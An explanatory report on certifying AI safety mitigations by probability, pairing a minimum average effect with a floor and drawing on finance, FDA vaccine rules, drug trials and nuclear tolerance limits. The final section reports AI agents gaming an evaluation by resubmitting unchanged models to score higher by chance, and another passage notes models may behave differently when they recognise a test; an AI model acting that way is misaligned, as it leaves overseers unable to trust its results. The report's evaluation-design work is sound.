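# Certifying AI safety mitigations by probability: minimum expected effect, floors and the limits of testing

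## What does it mean to certify a safety mitigation by probability?

A safety mitigation is any measure meant to reduce a harm from an AI system, such as a filter on its answers, a training method or a rule about who may use it. Certifying a mitigation means declaring, on stated evidence, that it works well enough to rely on. Nobody can test a chatbot on every message people might send, so the evidence normally comes from a sample of trials, and a certificate based on a sample can only be a claim about probabilities.

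One way to frame that claim is as a two-part test. The mitigation's average effect must reach a stated minimum, and the probability that its effect falls below a stated floor must be small. No AI law or standard appears to contain the test in this form. It draws on the work of regulators and statisticians in other fields, who already pair a minimum with a floor, and on recent AI proposals with similar parts.

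### What a trial measures

One way to make a chatbot safer is to put a filter in front of it that scores each request for harmfulness and blocks the ones that score too high. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, studied this setup with a decision model called Jev guarding a small open language model. Of 720 prompts labeled "harmful", the language model answered 527 (73.2%) without the filter, while 17 answers (2.4%) got through with it.

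The effect of a mitigation is the proportional reduction in the harm rate, or 1 minus the ratio of the rate with the mitigation to the rate without it. Here that is 1 − 17/527, or 96.8%. An effect of 0% means the filter doesn't change the harm rate, and a negative effect means it increases the rate.

That figure depends on the outcome measure, which is the rule for deciding whether a trial counts as harmful, including the person or model that applies it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a prompt as answered when a response reached the user and matched none of 14 typical refusal phrases. One of them read 40 of the unfiltered answers and found that 34 were harmful and six were safe. So 96.8% is the reduction in answers to harmful prompts, which only approximates the reduction in harm.

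The effect also depends on the setting, which is a single deployment context, such as a product, user group, language or task. The 720 prompts came from AdvBench and the unsafe half of XSTest. The filter's effect was 99.4% on the AdvBench prompts, which Jev recognised easily, and 91.6% on the XSTest prompts, which Jev scored with less confidence. A less strict version of the filter, which let doubtful requests through and checked some of the answers afterwards, stayed at 99% on AdvBench but dropped to 79% on XSTest.

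Real deployments vary in more ways than that. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes and offices from several countries jointly tested two open models in ten languages. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but on privacy English was about 8 and 14 percentage points behind the best other language. Against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its rules), at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. These scores are for whole models, so they don't measure the effect of any single mitigation, but they suggest that a setting may have to be as narrow as one type of harm in one language.

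### The two-part test

Write E(S) for the effect of a mitigation in setting S, where S is a setting drawn from the operational domain, the range of inputs and conditions to which the certificate applies. The mitigation passes if the evidence supports both of these statements with confidence 1 − α:

1. the average of E(S) is at least m;
2. the probability that E(S) < f is at most δ.

Here m is the minimum expected effect, f is the floor below which the mitigation counts as having failed in a setting, and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. The certificate's error rate, α, is the largest acceptable chance of passing a mitigation that does not meet the standard.

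Suppose a regulator picks m = 50%, f = 30% and δ = 5%, and for now that the true effects are known, so α plays no role. The regulator is considering three mitigations for certification, each for use in ten equally common settings.

| Mitigation | True effect | Average | Share of settings below 30% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% in nine settings, 0% in the tenth | 72% | 10% | Fails the floor |
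| B | 60% in every setting | 60% | 0% | Passes |
| C | 40% in every setting | 40% | 0% | Fails the minimum |

Mitigation A has the best average effect but leaves one group of users with no protection. Mitigation C gives every group some protection, but too little to be worth certifying.

A regulator who dropped one part and tightened the other could misjudge some mitigations. Raising the minimum average to 70% and dropping the floor would pass A and reject B, which is the wrong way round if the aim is to avoid leaving groups unprotected. Raising the floor to 50% and dropping the minimum average would sort these three correctly, but it would also reject a mitigation that cuts harm by 90% in nine settings and 40% in the tenth, even though its average is 85% and no setting is near zero. Neither part guarantees the other. The average can be 50% with about 71% of settings below a 30% floor, if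 the rest are near 100%. And if the effect is never negative, meeting the floor in 95% of settings guarantees an average of only 28.5%.

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes a related approach based on decision theory. He simulates many runs of an AI agent's decision rule and discards any rule whose probability of breaking a constraint, or whose average loss in the worst cases, exceeds a cap. He then compares expected utility among the remaining rules. His probabilities are over simulated futures, while the test above uses probabilities over settings, but both use two criteria because the average can be acceptable even when the worst cases are bad.

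Real moderation systems can resemble Mitigation A. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems on hateful statements without slurs or profanity in eleven languages. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 9–24% of the statements in nine languages, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin script. If a platform deleted everything the model flagged, the effect would be the share of hateful statements caught. The average effect across the eleven languages would be about 76%, far above a 50% minimum, but the effect in Hindi would be 23%, below a 30% floor. One language in eleven is 9%, which exceeds the 5% allowed at δ = 5%, so the model fails.

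This evidence has limits. Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, which is a different task from moderating hate speech. The test statements came from only about 20 templates per language, and the researchers have ties to a company that builds safety systems. Chance also produces some spread between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that ten languages with an identical 10% error rate, tested on 100 cases each, would show an average gap of 9.2 points between best and worst. For Qwen3Guard, the observed gap was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so chance alone does not explain it.

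Testers can't reliably guess the weakest setting and check only that one. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text, the obvious place to expect weakness.

Whether a mitigation passes can depend on how the regulator weights the settings. If the tenth setting in the example carries 1% of the traffic instead of 10%, and the regulator weights by traffic, A's average rises to 79.2%, its failure probability falls to 1%, and it passes, even though the people in that setting still get no benefit. Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing the error rate of the worst-served language alongside any summary, which seems a sensible addition to a certificate under any weighting.

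A regulator would also need a separate limit on how often a mitigation blocks harmless content, because the test covers only harm reduction. A filter that blocks every message has an effect of 100% everywhere. Jev raised refusals of harmless prompts from 3 in 250 to 27 in 250. PolyGuard, another of the systems in the eleven-language comparison, caught at least 60% of the hateful statements in every language and would clear both thresholds on its raw scores, but it also flagged 57–69% of the harmless statements that resembled them.

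### Spread between settings and doubt about the average

In practice nobody knows the true effects. Suppose testers try B on a small scale: 20 harmful prompts without it produce 10 harmful answers, and 20 other prompts with it produce 4. The observed effect is 60%, but another 40 prompts would have given different counts. A confidence interval expresses this. It is a range that testers calculate by a method which, if they repeated the whole experiment many times, would capture the true value in a stated share of the repetitions, usually 95%. For these counts the 95% interval runs from about −7% to 85%. With 200 prompts on each side and the same proportions it narrows to 45–71%, and with 2,000 to 56–64%. (This assumes independent trials, in which the result of one gives no information about another once the underlying rate is known.)

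"The probability that the effect falls below the floor" can mean two things. It can mean the share of settings in which the effect is under 30%, since the effect varies between settings. Or it can mean the probability that the true average effect is under 30%, which is uncertain because the data are limited.

More data removes uncertainty about a mitigation's average effect but doesn't change how much the effect varies between settings. After a million trials, testers would know that A's average effect is 72% and that there is almost no chance the true average is under 30%, but one setting in ten would still have no protection. B works equally well everywhere, but testers can't show this from a small trial.

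Medical researchers have worked through this confusion in meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many studies. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, re-analysed 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. They took 5 points on a quality-of-life questionnaire as the smallest benefit that matters to patients. The average improvement was 7.39 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.47 to 10.30. That interval measures only how precisely the average is known. They used a prediction interval to show the range of effects across comparable studies, which ran from an improvement of about 20 points to a worsening of about 5. They estimated that the programmes would bring a worthwhile benefit in 65.2% of comparable studies and do appreciable harm in 2.6%.

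The probability that the benefit falls short of 5 points is about 35% if the question is about spread, but roughly 5% if it is about the average. The second figure follows from the published interval, assuming normally distributed error in the estimate and no prior knowledge. With the same data and threshold, a certificate with δ = 10% would therefore fail if it referred to the spread and pass if it referred to the average.

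The formula for the prediction interval shows where the difference comes from:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between studies. Adding data shrinks SE but not τ. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table. The published intervals imply an SE of about 1.5 points and a τ of about 5.9, so nearly all of the width comes from real differences between places.

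The probability in a floor should describe how the effect varies between settings, because that is what protects people. Doubt about the data belongs in the confidence level. A complete statement would be that, with 95% confidence, the filter removes at least 30% of the harm in at least 95% of settings in the operational domain. The first 95% is the confidence level, and the second is the share of settings. Statisticians call a range of this type a tolerance interval, and ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data determination of statistical tolerance intervals* sets out procedures for calculating one.

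An ordinary prediction interval is not a full substitute, because a 95% interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many repetitions (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*). Any single published interval may cover fewer, and coverage varies widely when there are few studies.

The probability should describe doubt about the average only when a product has a single setting, such as one task in one language. The effect then has no spread across settings, and the floor is a lower limit on one number. If a developer tests in one setting, or pools several, readers may wrongly assume the result holds in every setting. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards institute, similarly warns that common ways of reporting AI benchmark results may conflate different notions of performance. According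 to the trade outlet Executive Gov, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar ones.

This kind of prediction applies only if the new case is similar to those already tested. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter introduced it in 2009 in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* and limited it to a new study "sufficiently similar" to the existing ones. A filter's results in ten European languages therefore can't be used to predict its effect in a non-European language unless someone can argue that the language is similar enough to those ten.

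How small δ should be depends on the decision. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* estimates the probability that a drug treatment would beat the control in a new trial at 0.82 for one outcome and 0.79 for another. The researchers considered these probabilities high enough to justify larger trials, but they leave about a one-in-five chance of no benefit, which would be too high for telling the public that a safeguard works.

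### Certifying a mitigation and certifying a system

The test described so far compares a mitigation with its absence. A regulator may care more about how often the finished product fails, whatever is inside it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on that failure rate, with no comparison to an unprotected version. A public authority sets the largest acceptable failure probability, also written δ, and the range of inputs that the certificate covers. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ.

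A product can qualify for one certificate and not the other. Jev's 96.8% effect is well above a 50% minimum, but the guarded chatbot still answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts, so on those prompts it would fail a system test with δ = 1%. The reverse can happen if a cautious model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests and a filter reduces this to 0.8 in 10,000. The system may be acceptable, but the filter's effect is only 20%, so it fails the 50% minimum. A mitigation certificate helps a developer choose components, but it does not automatically transfer to a different model, which may already refuse the requests the filter is good at catching.

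### The two errors

Under either kind of certificate, a bad mitigation can pass or a good one can fail. The limit α applies only to the chance that a bad one passes. If the chance of wrongly passing each part of the test is at most α, the chance of a bad mitigation passing the whole test is also at most α. This is because a mitigation that misses the standard misses at least one part, and it can't pass both without wrongly passing that one.

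This makes good mitigations more likely to be rejected, because they have two chances to fail. B truly cuts harm by 60%, but with 200 prompts on each side its interval started at 45%, so a regulator who wants the whole interval above 50% would reject it. With 2,000 prompts on each side, it would meet the minimum. The choice of statistical method also matters. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound they concede is very conservative, so developers might retrain or abandon models that were already safe enough.

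An α of 5% also allows more than 5% of certificates to be wrong. Suppose developers submit 100 filters, of which 80 fall short of the standard, and the test passes 80% of the good ones. On average, up to four bad filters pass along with 16 good ones, so up to one certificate in five is false. If a developer tests the same bad filter on 20 fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass rises to as much as 64%, so a regulator would need to see the failed attempts too.

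## Where have regulators and statisticians combined a minimum effect with a floor?

In the 1950s, economists set out a rule for investors that required a good average return together with a small chance of disaster. Drug regulators, trial statisticians and nuclear engineers have since built similar rules. In some of these rules the probability describes the spread of results, and in others it describes doubt about the average, so an AI regulator has to check which one a rule uses before copying it.

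### Safety-first rules in economics

A. D. Roy (1952), in *Safety First and the Holding of Assets*, argued that investors care first about avoiding disaster. His investor names a disaster level of return, d, and picks the portfolio with the smallest chance of ending below it. Roy assumed that the investor knows only each portfolio's average return, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. He then used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can stray far from its average:

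P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (μ − d)²

The investor minimizes this bound by choosing the portfolio with the highest (μ − d)/σ. A higher average return helps only because it is further above the disaster level, d.

Lester Telser's *Safety First and Hedging* (1955) limits the chance of disaster. Its investor rejects every portfolio whose chance of a return below a disaster level, d, exceeds a cap, then chooses the one with the highest expected return from the rest. For example, if disaster is a loss of more than 10% and the cap is 5%, the investor rejects any portfolio with more than a 5% chance of losing more than 10%.

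| Portfolio | Average return | Standard deviation | Chance of losing more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 10% | 15% | 9.1% |
| Mixed | 7% | 9% | 2.9% |
| Bonds | 5% | 4% | Under 0.01% |

An investor who looks only at average return buys the shares, one who follows Roy's rule buys the bonds, and one who follows Telser's buys the mixed portfolio.

Telser's rule is the closest precedent for the two-part test, and Duffey's procedure for AI agents has the same structure. But Telser was ranking options against each other, while a regulator usually has to judge one product by itself, so the regulator has to replace "as high as possible" with "at least m".

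The probability in both rules describes how returns vary from one period to the next. Neither rule has an error rate for the certificate, since both treat the averages and standard deviations as known. The results also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. For the mixed portfolio, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the chance of disaster is below 28%, nearly ten times the bell-curve figure. An investor who relied only on this inequality would have to reject all three portfolios.

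Erik Lichtenberg and David Zilberman applied this reasoning to regulation in *Efficient Regulation of Environmental Health Risks* (1988). In their model, a regulator looks for the cheapest policy that keeps a health risk, such as cancer from contaminated water, below a limit with a stated probability, which serves as the margin of safety. Some policies mainly lower the average risk and others mainly reduce the uncertainty around it. The cheapest way to meet the limit is generally to combine the two, relying more on reducing uncertainty as the required probability rises.

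Their probability mixes the two readings. A health risk can be uncertain because people's exposure varies and because scientists don't know exactly how toxic a chemical is. Mixing them is reasonable for choosing a policy today but less useful for a certificate. If a developer were told that its filter has a 10% chance of failing, it wouldn't know whether to run more tests or fix the filter.

### The 50% and 30% standard for COVID-19 vaccines

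In June 2020, before any large trial of a COVID-19 vaccine had reported, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers that a vaccine's estimated efficacy in a placebo-controlled trial had to be at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), an FDA briefing document for its outside advisers, reprints the rule. Efficacy is the proportional reduction in cases compared with the placebo group, and the effect of an AI mitigation is calculated the same way.

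The FDA did not normally put numbers like these in its vaccine guidance. The trade publication Pink Sheet wrote that naming an efficacy rate appeared to set a precedent (*COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*).

Doran Fink, a senior official in FDA's vaccine office, gave the advisers the reasons that October in *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (Fink, 2020). He said a weak vaccine could do more harm than good, because people might feel protected and drop other precautions, and because its use could hold up the testing of better vaccines. He also warned that if the criteria were too lenient, the risk of deploying a weak vaccine would grow as more vaccines reached large trials. FDA applied the same two numbers to emergency authorisation as to full licensure.

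Fink's other concern was "bio-creep", in which quality gradually declines because new products are compared with weak ones. Once a good vaccine exists, it may be unethical to give trial participants a placebo, so developers compare a new vaccine with the existing one. FDA would accept the new one if the data ruled out a case rate more than 10% higher than with the old one. Suppose the first vaccine has an efficacy of 50% and each successor is as bad as that margin allows. After four rounds, efficacy has dropped to about 27%. If the first vaccine has an efficacy of 90%, it drops only to about 85%. A regulator who certified each new AI filter by comparing it with the last one would face the same drift, and a high minimum for the first filter would slow it.

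The 50% figure was a judgment. Peter Marks, who ran FDA's vaccine centre, said in a teleconference that the agency could not show a calculation behind it (Mezher, 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). He said that with a much lower bar, the lower bounds would start to include vaccines with very little efficacy, while a bar of 70% or 80% might mean no vaccine until the population had already gained immunity through infection.

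Both numbers in FDA's rule refer to one average, so the floor is about doubt rather than spread. Which number matters more depends on the size of the trial. With equal groups and an ordinary 95% interval, an estimate of exactly 50% has a lower bound of 30% when the trial has recorded about 150 cases of disease. With only 50 cases, the estimate has to reach about 65% before the lower bound clears 30%, so the floor decides the result. In trials with well over 150 cases, the 50% minimum decides it. (FDA also required wider intervals for trials that analysed their data more than once, which raises these figures somewhat.)

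A vaccine that, like Mitigation A in the earlier example, worked well in nine groups and not at all in the tenth could easily pass this rule. FDA wanted trials to include older people, ethnic minorities and people with other illnesses, but it set no floor for each group. Moderna later sought authorisation for children under six, in whom the vaccine's estimated efficacy was around or below 50%. According to Pink Sheet, Marks said that the standard had not changed but acknowledged that vaccines might be a little less than 50% effective in subpopulations. FDA authorised the vaccine in June 2022, relying mainly on a comparison of the children's antibody levels with those of young adults. In 2020, Fink had described this method as a way to extend a proven result to a new population, presuming that the disease and the vaccine's protection work similarly in both.

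In October 2023, FDA removed both numbers from the guidance and asked developers to justify whatever estimate and lower bound they proposed. Gingery (2023), in *US FDA Removes Minimum Efficacy Bar For COVID-19 Vaccines*, linked the change to the end of the public health emergency. The 30% floor returned in May 2025, when two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that trials in lower-risk adults should ideally show a lower bound above 30%. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Outlines Updated Requirement for Placebo-Controlled Trials in Vaccine Research* (2025) reports that they also wanted symptomatic disease as the main outcome and at least six months of follow-up.

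So FDA changed its thresholds twice in five years, as the disease and the available alternatives changed. Thresholds for AI safeguards would probably change too. A regulator could plan for this by writing m and f into guidance, which is easier to revise than a statute.

### Dual-criterion trials

Statisticians were already using a similar pair of requirements to decide which drugs deserve larger trials. In an ordinary trial, success means statistical significance, a result that would be unlikely if the drug did nothing. A large enough trial can reach significance with an effect too small to interest a doctor. *Beyond p-values* (Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander, 2016) gives the example of a conventional cancer trial that runs until 508 patients have died or had their disease progress. The trial would count as a success with an estimated 16% reduction in the rate of these events, even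 if clinicians wanted at least 20%.

Their dual-criterion design makes the required effect explicit. The drug succeeds if the result is significant and the estimated effect also reaches a "decision value", which the designers agree with clinicians beforehand. For normally distributed data, the smallest sample that will do is:

n_min = σ² × z_α² / (NV − DV)²

NV is the null value, meaning no effect, and DV is the decision value. σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and z_α is the cutoff on the bell curve set by α, the false-positive rate that the designers will accept. At n_min, an estimate that just reaches the decision value is also just statistically significant. Halving the distance between the decision value and the null value quadruples the sample size.

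The design's first worked example is a lung cancer trial that compared standard care with and without a new drug. The outcome was the hazard ratio, which is the rate of disease progression or death with the drug divided by the rate without it. Patients on standard care typically went about five months without progression. Experts wanted at least two more months, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.70, or a 30% reduction in the rate. The designers accepted a false-positive rate of 10%, for which z is 1.28. On the logarithmic scale, no effect is 0, the decision value is −0.357 and σ is 2, so the trial needed at least 4 × 1.28² / 0.357² events, which rounds up to 52. The designers chose 70 to give a drug that was better than the minimum a higher chance of succeeding.

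Such a trial has four possible outcomes:

- The result is significant and the estimate reaches the decision value. The drug moves on to larger trials.
- The result is not significant and the estimate falls short. Development stops.
- The result is significant but the estimate falls short. This is inconclusive, and it tends to happen in large trials.
- The estimate reaches the decision value but the result is not significant. This is also inconclusive, and it tends to happen in small trials.

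With 70 events, the last outcome cannot occur, because 70 is more than the minimum of 52. A result can still be significant but fall short of the minimum effect if the estimated hazard ratio is between 0.70 and 0.736. The table shows how often a drug would succeed for different true hazard ratios.

| True hazard ratio | Success with 52 events | Success with 70 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.7% | 92.0% |
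| 0.6 | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 0.7 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| 0.9 | 18.2% | 14.7% |
| 1.0 (no effect) | 9.9% | 6.8% |

In their text, Roychoudhury and colleagues give the false-positive rate of the 70-event design as 0.032, which seems to be a slip. Their table lists 0.032 as the chance that a useless drug gives an inconclusive result and 0.068 as the chance that it succeeds, and the formula also gives 0.068 for success.

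A drug whose true hazard ratio is exactly 0.70 succeeds half the time, because chance is about equally likely to make the estimate better or worse than the truth. A bigger trial narrows the scatter around 0.70 but doesn't move its centre, so the success rate stays the same. Some reviewers objected that a 50% success rate meant the study was too small. Roychoudhury and colleagues answer that a drug exactly at the threshold gives no reason to favour either decision, and that extra patients should raise the success rate of drugs better than the threshold and lower it for worse ones, as they do in the table.

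The FDA's vaccine rule has the same structure, with 30% efficacy in place of "no effect" and 50% as the decision value. In a trial with about 150 cases, a vaccine with a true efficacy of 50% would pass about half the time, and one with 60% would pass nearly nine times in ten. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a vaccine with a true efficacy well above 50%.

The two-part test for AI mitigations is stricter because it requires confidence that the true average is at least m, while FDA and the dual-criterion designers required only that the estimate reach the minimum. If the lung cancer trial had needed to show with 90% confidence that the true hazard ratio was 0.70 or better, the estimate would have had to be about 0.52. A drug with a true hazard ratio of exactly 0.70 would then have passed 10% of the time instead of 50%. A regulator could reasonably choose either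 version. Requiring only that the estimate reach the minimum approves more good products, but it also approves about half of those whose true effect is exactly the minimum and some that are worse.

As in FDA's rule, the probability in a dual-criterion trial describes uncertainty about the drug's average effect. The design has no way to detect a drug that helps most patients a lot and a few not at all.

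### Tolerance limits and the 95/95 rule

Nuclear engineers use a rule that addresses the spread of outcomes. When a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel heat up, and US regulations cap their temperature at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers can't test this by breaking pipes in real reactors, so they simulate the accident. They know some inputs only roughly, such as how fast heat passes from the metal to the remaining water, so they assign each of these a probability distribution, draw a random set of values for each run and record the peak temperature. Under the 95/95 rule, they must show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all the runs they could have drawn stay below the limit.

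The number of runs comes from *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits*, a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Engineers don't know the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below, but they can find a temperature that is very likely to be above it.

1. A single random run has a 95% chance of staying below T.
2. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them stay below T is 0.95ⁿ.
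3. In every other case, at least one run reaches T, so the hottest run is at least as hot as T.
4. The engineers want this to happen with at least 95% probability, so they need 1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95.
5. This means that n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, which is 58.4.

They therefore need 59 runs. If the hottest of the 59 stays under the limit, the reactor design passes.

The proof doesn't assume a bell curve or any other particular shape, and 59 runs are enough whether the simulation has five uncertain inputs or fifty. These properties make the method attractive for AI, where nobody knows how effects are distributed across settings. If a regulator drew 59 settings at random, measured the effect in each accurately and found all of them above the floor, that would support the second part of the two-part test at δ = 5% and α = 5%. Smaller samples give much less confidence. If a moderation system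 had cleared the floor in all eleven languages that Sabadin and colleagues tested, and those languages had been a random draw, the confidence would have been only 43%.

The method often fails good designs, because a single run above the limit is enough to fail. A design that stays below the limit in exactly 95% of possible runs passes 4.8% of the time, as intended, but one that stays below it in 99% of runs passes only 55% of the time. Engineers can reduce this problem by planning 93 runs and judging the design by the second-hottest. They have to plan the extra runs in advance, because adding them after a failure would give a bad design a second chance to pass.

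The 95/95 rule has a floor but no minimum average, so it is a precedent for only half of the two-part test. The rule formally separates real variation from uncertainty, but much of the variation between runs reflects engineers' uncertainty about fixed quantities, such as a given reactor's rate of heat transfer under given conditions. Settings for an AI filter actually differ, so the share of settings above the floor would describe real variation.

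The 5% tolerance for a nuclear reactor applies only after a rare accident has already happened, so it is less generous than it may look beside aviation regulators' target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Chatbots receive harmful requests every day, so a system certificate might need a much smaller δ, and therefore far more trials.

### Endpoints, controls and populations

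The medical and nuclear rules relied on outcomes that different people could measure the same way. FDA's recommended definition of a COVID-19 case was a positive laboratory test plus at least one of eleven listed symptoms, and the reactor limit is a temperature. But FDA officials have disagreed about substitutes for clinical outcomes. In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Prasad (2025) partly overruled his own review team on a Pfizer vaccine. He accepted antibody levels as evidence for people at high risk but not for healthy people, because a rise in antibodies doesn't always mean less disease. AI testers often use substitutes too. Cognetti and Krishnamachari, for example, searched for refusal phrases instead of judging every answer.

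FDA and the lung cancer researchers could also compare results with a control group. AI testers can make a closer comparison, because they can send the same prompt to a model with and without its filter, while a vaccine trial can't observe the same person both vaccinated and unvaccinated. But outside testers may not have access to the unfiltered model, and a developer may not have kept a comparable version from before it applied a safety training method. The second example in Roychoudhury and colleagues is a trial with no control group, since every patient received the drug. Its designers had to take the null value, a tumour response rate of 7.5%, from earlier publications and discussions with clinicians. If that figure had been wrong for their patients, the trial could have shown an effect that the drug didn't have.

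A defined population is probably the hardest thing to reproduce for AI. Vaccine developers could enrol the kinds of people who would later receive the vaccine, and Wilks's proof works because engineers draw their runs at random from distributions they have written down. AI developers have no comparable list of settings from which to draw 59, and people who want harmful answers change their prompts when a filter blocks them. Vaccine regulators have had a slower version of this problem. In 2025 Prasad noted that scientists were debating whether Pfizer's earlier studies still applied, now that the virus had mutated and far more people had some immunity.

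## How is the average effect of an AI mitigation measured?

Testers can estimate a mitigation's average effect by running the same prompts with and without it, by randomly assigning people to different versions of a system, or by comparing records from before and after its release. Each method produces two harm rates, and testers must then estimate how much chance could have affected the ratio between them.

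### From two harm rates to an interval

Suppose testers send 500 harmful prompts to a chatbot without a mitigation and get 50 harmful answers. They send 500 other prompts to the protected version and get 20. A ratio of two rates can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so its errors are lopsided. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose errors are closer to symmetrical:

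1. The harm rates are 10% and 4%, so the ratio is 0.4 and the estimated effect is 60%.
2. The natural logarithm of 0.4 is −0.916.
3. Its standard error is √(1/20 − 1/500 + 1/50 − 1/500), which is 0.257.
4. The 95% interval for the logarithm is −0.916 ± 1.96 × 0.257, or −1.420 to −0.413.
5. Converting back gives ratios of 0.242 to 0.662, so the effect is between about 34% and 76%.

This mitigation would pass a 50%/30% rule like the FDA's for vaccines. If the testers had used 200 prompts for each version and found 20 and 8 harmful answers, the estimate would still be 60%. But the standard error would rise to 0.406 and the interval would widen to 11–82%, so the mitigation would fail.

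The largest terms in step 3 are 1/20 and 1/50, so the width of the interval depends mainly on how many harmful answers the testers see, and much less on how many prompts they send. Mitigation B's interval was narrower with the same 200 prompts per version because half the unprotected answers were harmful. Rarer harms need more prompts to give an equally narrow interval. At the harm rates in this example, a regulator who wanted the lower bound to reach 50% would need about 2,550 prompts per version.

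### The same prompts with and without the mitigation

Sending different prompts to each version adds noise, because one set may happen to be harder. In a paired comparison, testers send the same prompts to both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out what this gains when researchers compare two models on n questions:

variance (paired) = variance (unpaired) − 2 × Cov(x_A, x_B) / n

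Here x_A and x_B are the two models' expected scores on a question. Their covariance is positive when both models find the same questions hard. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the scores cuts the variance by a third without additional testing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired analysis can detect differences several times smaller.

Pairing can decide whether a mitigation passes. Suppose the mitigation in the 200-prompt example is a filter that can only block answers. The testers run the chatbot once, count 20 harmful answers, and find that the filter blocks 12 and lets 8 through. The standard error now depends on the number of prompts where the two versions differ, which is 12:

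√(12 / (20 × 8)) = 0.274

The interval narrows to 32–77%, so the filter passes the rule it failed with separate prompts. The interval would usually narrow less for a safety training method, because training can change the model's answer to any prompt. If three of the retrained model's eight harmful answers were to prompts the original had answered safely, the two versions would differ on 18 prompts, the lower bound would be about 23%, and the method would fail.

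Chatbots also vary in how they answer the same prompt, so Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of his examples, asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times halves it. Further repeats can remove at most two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, since that changes the behaviour being tested.

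All these intervals assume that the prompts are unrelated and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If the calculated standard error in the 500-prompt example were half its true value, the correct interval would start at about −10%, and the testers couldn't rule out that the mitigation had no effect.

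A paired comparison isolates a mitigation's effect only if nothing else differs between the versions. Developers more often publish comparisons between a new model and an old one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request a model didn't refuse counts as harm, harm fell by 79%. But the models differ in much more than their safety training, so the 79% doesn't measure the effect of any one mitigation.

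Anthropic's latest release allows a cleaner test. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Testers could therefore attribute any difference between them to the safeguards, though only vetted users can get direct access to Mythos.

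### Measuring training methods on ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared models before and after safety training on fixed sets of tests. AI agents devised the training methods. For each of ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken beliefs), five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried out methods on a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

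closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If the harm rate is 1 minus the score, the closed fraction is the same as the effect.

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. The geometric mean therefore includes a kind of floor, but a low one, since closing just 10% of the gap on the fourth benchmark would raise the geometric mean to 48%.

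The winning method for each failure was the best of roughly 150, so its score on these benchmarks is biased upwards. If testers measured 150 useless methods with a standard error of 10 points each, the best would appear to cut harm by about 26 points on average. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, including 26 where an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

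A fairer estimate needs tests that weren't used to choose the best method. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

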